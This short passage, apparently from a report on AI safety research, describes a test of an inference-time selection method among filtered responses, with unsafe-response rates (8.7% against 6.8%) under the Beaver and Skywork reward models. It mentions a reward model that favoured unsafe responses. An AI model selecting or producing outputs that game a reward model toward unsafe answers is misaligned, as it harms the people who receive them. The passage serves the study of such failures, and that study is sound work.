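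Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of InferenceTimePessimism that chooses among the responses that pass the filter. It kept the unsafe rate closer to its starting level with Beaver, which favoured unsafe responses. But it did worse than ordinary best-of-N with Skywork, which ranked unsafe responses low, returning them 8.7% of the time compared with 6.8%.
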